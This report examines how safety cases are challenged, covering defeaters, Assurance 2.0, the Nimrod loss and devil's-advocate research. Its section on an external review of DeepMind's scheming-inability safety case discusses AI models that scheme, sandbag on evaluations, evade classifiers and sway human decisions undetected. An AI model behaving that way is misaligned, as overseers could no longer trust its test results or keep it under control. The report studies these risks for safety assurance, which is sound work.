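# Adversarial and Independent Challenge of Developers' Safety Claims

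## What independent challenge of a safety claim is

Independent challenge of a safety claim is an attempt, by people who did not build the system, to show that the developer's claim is false or inadequately supported. Developers usually defend such a claim with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, railways, offshore oil companies and armed forces now write them too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their policies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

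Safety cases spread because regulators changed their requirements. Companies once had to comply with detailed codes, but Kelly (2003), a safety engineer at the University of York, described how European regulators had begun to require developers and operators to argue for themselves that their systems were acceptably safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise, so someone has to judge whether the arguments are convincing.

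### Checking and challenging

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new pressure cooker. The top claim of its safety case is that the cooker is safe enough for an adult who follows the instructions to use on a kitchen hob. Three sub-claims support it: the pot can withstand twice the pressure at which the safety valve opens, the valve opens reliably, and the lid cannot come off while the pot is under pressure. The manufacturer's evidence is burst tests on thirty pots, five hundred heating cycles for the valve, and a record of testers trying to force the lid.

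A reviewer who checks this case asks whether the manufacturer followed its method and reported its evidence correctly. The reviewer checks whether the laboratory burst thirty pots, whether anyone had calibrated the pressure gauge, and whether the figures in the safety case match the laboratory's log. The cooker passes if the answer to each is yes.

A reviewer who challenges the safety case tries to show that its conclusion is false or unsupported. The laboratory ran all five hundred cycles with plain water, so this reviewer cooks lentils, whose foam carries skins up into the valve. The pot may still burst even though every number in the safety case is correct.

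The manufacturer carries the burden of proof, so the challenger only has to show that the claim is unsupported and does not have to produce a burst pot. Pointing out that nobody tested the valve with food in the pot is enough. Safety engineers call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater, and a full structured argument for the opposite conclusion a counter-case.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a similar distinction in its report on third-party assessments. It separates "confirmation", in which outsiders examine how the developer carried out its own assessment, from "robustness", in which they apply their own methods. However, the Forum sorts reviews by whose methods the reviewer uses, not by whether the reviewer aims to check or to challenge. A reviewer who looks for weak inferences in the developer's documents is challenging them, but the Forum classifies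 that work as confirmation.

In practice, reviewers tend to check paperwork rather than challenge the safety claim. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that audits tended to "chase paper trails", and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave (2017) had found the same habit in military aviation, and repeated the inspector's evidence to a conference of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

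### Why a developer's own argument is too favourable

Confirmation bias leads people who set out to prove something to notice the evidence that supports it. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, writes that engineers whose goal is to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is safe and build their argument from that. She adds that a determined author can find an argument and supporting evidence for the safety of anything, even a dangerous system. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

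Presenting a safety argument as a diagram may make its omissions harder to notice. Squair (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed to experiments that Slovic and Fischhoff began in the 1970s with fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail. Readers tend to overlook missing branches. Squair saw no reason why the same effect would not apply to the diagrams in safety cases. Although reasonable, this is an inference from one kind of diagram to another.

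Financial incentives have the same effect. A company has often built the product by the time it writes its safety case, and an honest answer may mean redesigning it. Kelly calls the result an "apologetic safety case", in which, as Haddon-Cave relates, the author concedes that something does not quite work and then explains why that is all right. Leveson wrote in the same mailing-list thread that some American companies were promoting safety cases in the hope of avoiding the rigorous hazard analysis that existing standards required. She based this on calls from government staff, company lawyers and engineers, not on a survey. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is an outside critique of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. It gives both conflicted incentives and confirmation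 bias as reasons for external review.

The selection of evidence would also be a problem, even if everyone read the evidence without bias. The cooker's manufacturer chose to test with water and chose the number of cycles. If a batch of valves had failed in an earlier trial, it could have called that trial a prototype and left it out. An impartial reader of the resulting file will still be too confident, because the reader sees only the evidence the manufacturer selected. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists the selective use of supportive data among the common flaws that reviewers look for in AI safety reasoning.

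Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They want challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct low in the fuselage, most likely after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the manufacturers had designed the danger into the aircraft in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

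The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was meant to identify hazards such as this fire risk. Between 2001 and 2005 BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's project team for the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and that Nimrod XV230 would not have been lost.

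BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work, and it signed off the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off as well, without having read any of the reports. The project team then worked through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

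Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. The assumption persisted even after a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. At the time, the defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% over five years. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised in a *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished.

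Nimrod is a good example of the need for adversarial review, but a simple check would have caught part of the failure. Anyone who counted the hazards in the BAE Systems reports would have seen that some were still open, but nobody did. A check would not have been enough for the "Tolerable" rating given to H73, because it could only have confirmed that the project team had categorised the hazard and moved on. Someone had to challenge the rating by asking what happens when fuel meets a pipe at 400 degrees, in a part of the aircraft that the crew cannot reach and that has no automatic fire suppression. QinetiQ was nominally the independent adviser throughout but, on Haddon-Cave's account, never clarified what its role was.

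Haddon-Cave's complaint about military safety cases in general was that their writers argued that a platform was safe when they should have been examining why hazards might make it unsafe. He wanted the Ministry to rename them "Risk Cases". The Ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement of December 2009, but Feakins and colleagues count the Ministry among the authorities that reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3* still gives guidance on safety cases and includes a chapter on the pitfalls that Nimrod exposed.

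### Leveson's argument and the reply to it

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, observes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. Her remedy is more drastic, however. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, restricts the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, and she distrusts the direction of that argument. A colleague summed up her worry in another message in the 2014 thread, writing that the regulator slips into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when it should play an adversarial role. On this view, a reviewer should begin with the accident, work out how the system could kill someone, and then try to show that it can happen.

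Leveson's method, called STPA, does this systematically. The analyst draws a model of what controls what in the system, states the constraints that must hold to keep people from getting hurt, and searches for scenarios that violate them. Leveson reports using it on a new American missile defence system, in a "non-advocate" assessment of the risk of inadvertent launch. The assessment turned up so many scenarios that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of them, every component was working as its designers intended, and the problem was cases missing from the software or obscure timing between components. A reviewer checking component test reports would presumably have found nothing wrong. Leveson is describing her own method, which calls for some caution, but a six-month delay is a large effect for a review.

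Peter Ladkin disagreed with Leveson on the mailing list, asking why the "DERs" of civil aviation do not suffer from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. These are engineers, often on a manufacturer's payroll, whom the American aviation regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf. The question is fair, but these engineers work to detailed standards that leave them less to argue about. Leveson also overstates what Nimrod proves. Her slides put the primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases, whereas Haddon-Cave blamed old design flaws, the three organisations and years of cuts, and still called safety cases "invaluable".

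Under a prescriptive standard there is still an argument for safety, but nobody has to write it down. Rushby points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a fault in this unwritten argument can go unrecognised, since the applicant only has to show that its evidence satisfies the standard. If the standard for a pressure cooker requires five hundred valve cycles in water, the manufacturer can run them and pass without making any written claim that a critic could dispute. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to state that tests with water show the valve will work in a kitchen. A critic can then object that some foods, such as lentils, foam and can clog the valve.

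In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson accepts what Leveson says about confirmation bias, and gives it as the reason the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. Wilkinson regulated North Sea oil for Britain's Health and Safety Executive after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. He finds no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases. But he concedes that few rigorous studies exist of whether safety cases work, since major disasters are rare and it is hard to separate the influence of a safety case from other influences.

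So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Writing assumptions down helps only if someone then challenges them, and Leveson complains that regulators do not. Squair, who had changed his mind about safety cases more than once, wrote that he would have more faith in them if they routinely had to face "pitiless non-advocate reviews". In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that these reviewers typically come in only occasionally, and mostly towards the end.

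### Five questions for comparing reviews

Whether a challenge does any good depends a great deal on the arrangements around it. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who may challenge? The people at RAF Kinloss who flew and maintained the Nimrods knew the aircraft best. They had no part in its safety case, and very few of them knew that it existed.
2. What can they see? BAE Systems kept the number of open hazards to itself. The outside team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked without the hazard analyses that would normally lie behind one, so it could not tell whether DeepMind had done them.
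3. How long do they have? The Nimrod safety case changed hands during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The stage at which reviewers arrive matters as well as the hours they get, because a late objection is an expensive one to accept.
4. Who must answer them? Many of BAE Systems' open hazards carried only a vague recommendation of "further work". If nobody has a duty to reply to an objection, it can simply lapse.
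5. What happens if they are right? A report of 1998 warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the safety of the Nimrod fleet. The warning was sound, and the Ministry did not sufficiently heed it. When the missile defence assessment found its launch scenarios, deployment stopped.

This report compares devil's advocates and internal red teams, contested hearings on nuclear reactor licences, expert advisory committees, public comment on technical findings, and external reviews of AI developers' risk reports. The external reviews began in 2025 and include those by the evaluation group METR.

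## How a safety argument is attacked

A challenger can attack a safety argument's claims, the evidence for them, or the inferences from the evidence to the claims. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) sorts defeaters by which of these they attack. It starts from reasoning of the form "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is evidence, C is a claim, and every item after "unless" is a defeater. The list ends in dots because nobody ever has the complete list of exceptions.

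The pressure cooker's manufacturer argues that the valve opens reliably because it passed five hundred heating cycles. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as a customer's report that the valve jammed. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a discovery that the test rig also counted cycles in which the valve never lifted. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the valve may have opened five hundred times with plain water in the cooker, but that doesn't show it will open when the cooker contains lentils.

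Each of these objections needs a different answer. If the counter is suspect, the manufacturer can repeat the test with a better one. If the objection is to testing with water, the manufacturer can run new tests with food or narrow its claim to boiling water. If a valve has jammed in someone's kitchen, it probably needs a new design.

### Recording a doubt and settling it

Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, gives defeaters a formal place in the safety case. Its standard is "indefeasibility", which means that the case's writers must have dealt with every doubt they know of, and that no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a doubt should propagate through the case.

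Someone attaches a doubt, called a defeater, to a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. It can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The affected claim then counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. An investigator either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific objection supported by its own small argument. If that argument fails, the defeater is refuted and the original case stands. If it succeeds, the authors must either change the case, and possibly the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk and justify in writing why it is small enough to tolerate. Refuted defeaters can stay on file so that the next person with the same doubt can find the answer.

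A successful defeater normally shows that a claim is unsupported rather than false. If the argument for the valve fails, the cooker may still be safe, and concluding that it is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The challenger's burden of proof is light because they only need to show that the claim is unsupported.

In one worked example, an electrician who has installed a new light argues that it is fine because the bulb, switch and wiring all work and nothing else needs considering. A critic attacks this last claim, because the parts may work today but fail soon. The electrician replies that the bulb is an LED, which has a long life. That answers the objection for the bulb but not for the switch or wiring, so the objection stays open and the claim that the light is fine loses its support. The electrician has to rewrite the case so that "fine" includes a stated working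 life.

The Nimrod safety case could not have been closed under these rules, because 40% of its hazards were open. But a team can get around them by accepting a defeater as a residual risk. The Nimrod project team did much the same when it rated hazard H73 "Tolerable". Recording the justification for accepting a risk helps only if someone other than its author reads it sceptically.

### Eliminative argumentation

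Some safety engineers build the whole safety case by raising doubts and refuting them. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one establishes a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed this into eliminative argumentation, in which the author starts from the statement "the system is unsafe", lists the ways it could be true, and refutes them one by one. If any of them is left unrefuted, the case fails. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments, but Assurance 2.0 accommodates this style through what they call an exact defeater, the precise negation of a claim.

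Doubting has to stop somewhere, so the notation includes "argument terminators", as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains. One of them, "Is OK", marks an inference whose premise is logically equivalent to its conclusion, so no undercutting defeater can exist. Terminators are good places for a challenger to look because each one marks a point where the author decided to stop doubting.

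Goodenough and his co-authors also proposed a score, the Baconian probability. An author who has identified ten defeaters and resolved eight writes 8|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A more serious problem is that the score leaves out defeaters the author didn't think of, where most of the danger lies. A lazy author who identifies three defeaters and resolves them all scores 3|3, which looks better than a thorough author's 18|20.

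### Evidence that could have come out differently

Assurance 2.0 also asks how well a piece of evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite. *Assurance 2.0* recommends comparing the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false. One measure, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

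The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a valve that works in any kitchen has a 99% chance of passing the water test, and a valve that clogs on food has a 90% chance. The measure is then 0.05, so the five hundred cycles are almost worthless as evidence about kitchens. If a test with lentils kept the first chance at 99% but cut the second to 10%, the measure would be 0.82. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using numbers at all, but a reviewer can still usefully ask of every test result whether an unsafe system would have passed too.

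Confidence in the whole case is harder to quantify. Barrett and colleagues tried it in 2025 on a fragment of an argument that an AI model could not help cyber attackers. All seven components of the fragment were necessary, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubted that anyone could reach such figures for judgements about the future. This helps the challenger, since a doubt that lowers confidence in one component to 90% lowers the total to about 86%. But such totals are suspect whether they are high or low. Graydon and Holloway, whose work Bloomfield and Rushby cite, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and got implausible results from each by altering the inventors' own examples.

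### Counter-cases and risk cases

A critic who goes through a safety case claim by claim stays within the developer's argument and may never consider a subject the developer left out. A counter-case starts from the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the job to a different team, whose viewpoint may reveal unexpected defeaters. This team needs to find only one flaw that defeats the case. They also warn that a wholly independent counter-case may differ so much from the original that its objections are irrelevant. To avoid this, they propose starting by inverting the developer's case, so that its claims become things to doubt and the doubts it has dealt with become claims.

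That remedy sacrifices some of the independence. One suggestion made to Anthropic would instead increase it by having the red team write "risk cases" of its own, besides criticising safety cases, and requiring the developer's side to answer them. Haddon-Cave used the same name for a document that an operator writes about its own system. Here the critic writes it, so the developer no longer decides what is discussed. The cooker's safety case covers the pot, the valve and the lid. A critic writing a risk case might start with burns and ask what happens when a tall, full pot stands on a small burner. The manufacturer would then have to address tipping, which none of its three sub-claims mentions.

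A risk case takes more work than a list of objections, and its author needs information that the developer usually holds. It could also accidentally shift the burden of proof from the developer to the critic. A developer that refutes a risk case has ruled out one route to harm, but it still has to argue that its system is safe, so a risk case works better as an addition to a safety case than as a replacement.

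### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby left it to experience to show how useful counter-cases are. A team led by Stephen Barrett tried them, along with most of the rest of Assurance 2.0, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). Bloomfield was on the team, so its favourable view of the method comes partly from one of the method's inventors.

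In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is usable knowledge about itself and its surroundings. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Together, the premises imply that the model cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

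Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first studied the method, then each read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts to avoid influencing one another. Next they examined the scope of the case and the logic of each step. DeepMind had not supplied a model of the system, so they drew their own and worked out how such a system could do severe harm. Then they weighed the evidence, looked for counter-examples, and wrote three counter-cases.

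The team first had trouble with the scope. The top claim covers every kind of severe harm that a misaligned model might do, but the argument concerns only scheming. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the team adopted its own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The team also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The team's model of the system had eleven components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and human reviewers, but DeepMind tested only the language model.

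#### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The claim that an AI under ordinary workplace oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm assumes that humans under similar oversight cannot cause it. The team challenged this assumption with two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. People at both companies caused this harm without stealth, because they had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed.

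CrowdStrike is a real rebutting defeater. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half the team's threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, and that a saboteur would find it harder to get a deliberately harmful change past colleagues who would stop it if they understood it. That reply would defend a narrower premise about deliberate harm, but DeepMind would then need evidence for that premise, and the team found none. DeepMind promises "threat modelling and examples" at this point in the safety case, but the paper contains only a short paragraph saying that oversight of employees has historically been good enough.

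#### Grading the evidence

Following Assurance 2.0, the team asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. It graded the answers in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because it considered numbers too subjective.

| What the tests are meant to show | Grade |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
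| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The drop from moderate to weak comes from an undercutting defeater: the tests may be accurate, but they don't support everything the safety case infers from them. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model has to notice that it must edit a configuration file before it can go on, so the team counted about three distinct tests. Most of the eleven also ran in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up through memory. The team thought two of the five stealth tests gave real support, the ones in which the model had to cover its tracks or get past a classifier.

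The two team members who did this weighing valued it as a discipline but reported that the outputs "were not directly useful". This is a modest endorsement of a central tool of Assurance 2.0, from a team sympathetic to it.

#### The three counter-cases

Each counter-case is meant to show that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, not to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro will do harm.

Counter-case one attacks the use of evaluations with six arguments, any one of which would be enough if it held. One is that the model might have "sandbagged", or deliberately done badly on the tests, which DeepMind gave no argument to exclude. Another is that the tests record what a model did, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but did not act on it. A third is that safety-critical industries often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody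 can demonstrate by testing a black box.

The counter-case about human oversight is that DeepMind never specified who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, or how they would shut the model down. AI systems work faster than employees and produce more than people can read. Copies of one model can all fail in the same way. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

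The last counter-case is that tests of a product are never enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. A result for one version of a model does not carry over to the next unless somebody controls the changes. Someone also has to verify the testing software and have the authority to resist commercial pressure.

Some of the counter-cases are more specific to DeepMind than others. Hardly any AI developer could meet a standard of one failure in a billion or provide the organisational assurance expected in aviation, so these objections are weak evidence about the quality of DeepMind's safety case. The team concedes that many of the gaps reflect the state of the field. The findings about the nine near-identical tests and the missing threat modelling concern DeepMind's own work, and DeepMind could fix both problems.

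#### What the review added, and its limits

The outside team published a list of twenty defeaters and credited DeepMind with having already noted ten of them. DeepMind had written, for example, that its human baselines were few and noisy and that developers might deploy weaker oversight for economic reasons. The team still treated these weaknesses as unresolved because DeepMind had not estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable.

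The team found many of the main problems in its first unstructured reading, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them. The team says that closer contact with DeepMind would have let it reject the case early and ask for the missing material. Instead, it spent much of its time reconstructing things that DeepMind may already have had.

The review had only one round. DeepMind might have had good answers to some of the twenty defeaters, and a published exchange would have shown which ones remained valid. The team reviewed a published research paper and could not establish whether any deployment decision had relied on it. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. DeepMind had also limited its argument to the model's immediate successors within four months,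 and the review came out almost a year later. The review therefore shows that a small outside team can find substantial faults in a frontier safety case from public documents, but not whether such findings change what a developer does.

### What a clean review is worth

Barrett's team found many flaws. When a reviewer finds none, the result is harder to interpret, because the safety case may be sound or the reviewer may have missed a flaw.

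Let p be the chance, before the review, that the case has a serious flaw, and let d be the chance that the reviewer finds such a flaw if it exists. Assume that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. A clean review can then come about in two ways. The case is sound, with probability 1 − p, or it is flawed and the reviewer missed the flaw, with probability p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd, so after a clean review the chance of a serious flaw is

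p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If 60 of 200 safety cases are flawed (p = 0.3) and a reviewer catches half of the flawed ones (d = 0.5), 170 cases pass review, and 30 of those, or 18%, are flawed. A second reviewer who is equally good and fully independent catches 15 of the remaining 30, so 155 cases pass both reviews and 15 of those, or 10%, are flawed. But if the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first, the second review doubles the cost and finds nothing new, so the figure stays at 18%.

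| Chance of finding a flaw (d) | After one clean review | After two, fully independent | After two, identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

A clean report from a weak reviewer barely changes the figure from its starting point of 0.30. Results for real pairs of reviewers will fall between the last two columns, because people who trained in the same field and read the same documents tend to miss the same things. Goodenough and colleagues describe a similar result for arguments. Littlewood and Wright showed that adding a second argument to a safety case does not always raise confidence in the case, and can in theory lower it if the second argument casts doubt on parts of the first.

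Assuming that reviewers raise no false alarms is generous. If a reviewer objects to half of all sound cases and half of all flawed ones, their verdict gives no information about whether a case is sound. Long lists of defeaters raise this problem, because most safety cases will attract some objections and somebody has to decide which are serious.

People rarely know d, because calculating it requires counting the flaws that reviewers missed. Those flaws are usually discovered only through an accident, if at all, and serious accidents are rare. Reviews also differ in staff, access and time, so the record of one review is weak evidence about the next. The overlap between DeepMind's defeaters and the reviewers' list can't be used to estimate d, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's before they wrote their own.

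Planting known faults in a safety case would measure d directly. A third party inserts the faults, such as a test result from the wrong version of the model, a missing hazard, or a conclusion broader than its evidence. The reviewers know there may be planted faults, but not where or how many. If they find eight out of twenty, d is about 0.4, though with so few faults the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Giving the same document to two teams would also show how much they overlap in the faults they miss, which matters as much as d.

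Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, because somebody had to think of them first. The estimate of d is therefore likely to be too high, especially for kinds of flaw that nobody in the field has imagined yet. A team that misses most of the planted faults still learns that its clean reviews are very weak evidence that a safety argument is sound.

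## Devil's advocates and internal red teams

A company that wants its safety argument attacked can start with its own staff, who already know the product and can see confidential material. The oldest form of this is the devil's advocate. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where it referred to an official called the promoter of the faith, whose job was to argue against each candidate for sainthood, whatever he thought of them (Varol, 2018). A red team is a group with a similar job, and it often attacks the system as well as the argument. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy.

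### How assigned dissent works

Suppose the managing director of the pressure-cooker company wants an engineer to argue against the launch. If the head of product development chooses the engineer and later decides on the engineer's promotion, the engineer has a reason to argue less forcefully. It would be better for the managing director to choose the engineer.

The engineer also needs the laboratory's logs, because the finished safety case may leave out a failed batch of valves.

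The objections then have to reach someone who can stop the launch. The head of product development may not pass them on, and even if they reach the managing director, she can launch anyway. A stricter rule would require her to answer each objection in writing before the launch. She could still disagree, but other people could later read her reasons. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes "performative" unless companies track every finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and verify that the fix has not caused a new problem.

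### Assigned and sincere dissent

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave small groups of MBA students a business problem and assigned each group one of three methods. Consensus groups talked until everyone could accept a recommendation. In devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a recommendation and listed its assumptions, and the other half criticised it until both halves could accept a revised version. Dialectical inquiry groups also split in half, but the second half wrote a rival recommendation from opposite assumptions, and the two halves then debated until they agreed on a joint one. In safety-case terms, the devil's advocates raised defeaters and the dialectical inquiry groups wrote counter-cases.

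Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and readier to accept their group's decision. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason conflict helped and found that only the groups with built-in conflict did significantly better than the average of their own members.

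Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy did better than the common practice of giving decision-makers a single expert recommendation, but that dialectical inquiry did not clearly do so. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical groups, reversing the 1986 ranking, but took longer. These experiments therefore give little reason to prefer either counter-cases or lists of defeaters. They do favour having some organised conflict, although judging a business plan is a different task from finding a fault in a safety argument.

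Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether dissent still works when everybody knows that someone assigned it. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant decided how much compensation to award in a legal case, and saw arguments that she believed came from other people but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the sum should be low. In one condition person B agreed too, and in the others B argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards each participant listed her thoughts about the case.

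The devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of more support for the view they already held. In a further experiment published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues measured the quantity and quality of participants' solutions and varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one who the group knew believed the assigned position. Varol reports that groups with an appointed advocate were hardly more original than groups with no dissenter.

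Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar effect on how groups seek information. Groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already favour. Members who really disagreed reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did, partly by making the group less confident.

Devil's advocacy improved decisions in the management experiments but did little in Nemeth's. This may be because Schweiger's groups had to revise their plan until the critics accepted it, whereas Nemeth's participants could listen to the advocate and carry on as before. If so, requiring a group to answer its critics matters more than assigning someone to criticize. Neither set of experiments tested this directly.

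A manager who knows that one of the engineers has doubts should make that engineer the devil's advocate. When nobody has doubts, putting more effort into the opposing case may partly make up for it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She says this is "like a clone of authentic dissent", but she is judging one firm and has not compared it with firms that skip the memo.

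### Experts who take a side

Professional reviewers usually work for somebody, and this can affect their conclusions. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this effect on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). The experts attended a two-day workshop on assessing sex offenders and in exchange agreed to do paid work for a state agency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they returned some weeks later, and each met a real attorney and scored the risk posed by the offenders in the same four files. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

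Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect was d = 0.85, which means the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Other effects were smaller, and some experts showed no bias.

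Lawyers in real trials choose experts whose opinions suit them, so a gap between the two sides' experts might come entirely from selection. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, stress that their experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so selection cannot explain the result. Selection probably adds to the bias outside the laboratory. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. On average, those eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than the psychologists who would work for anyone.

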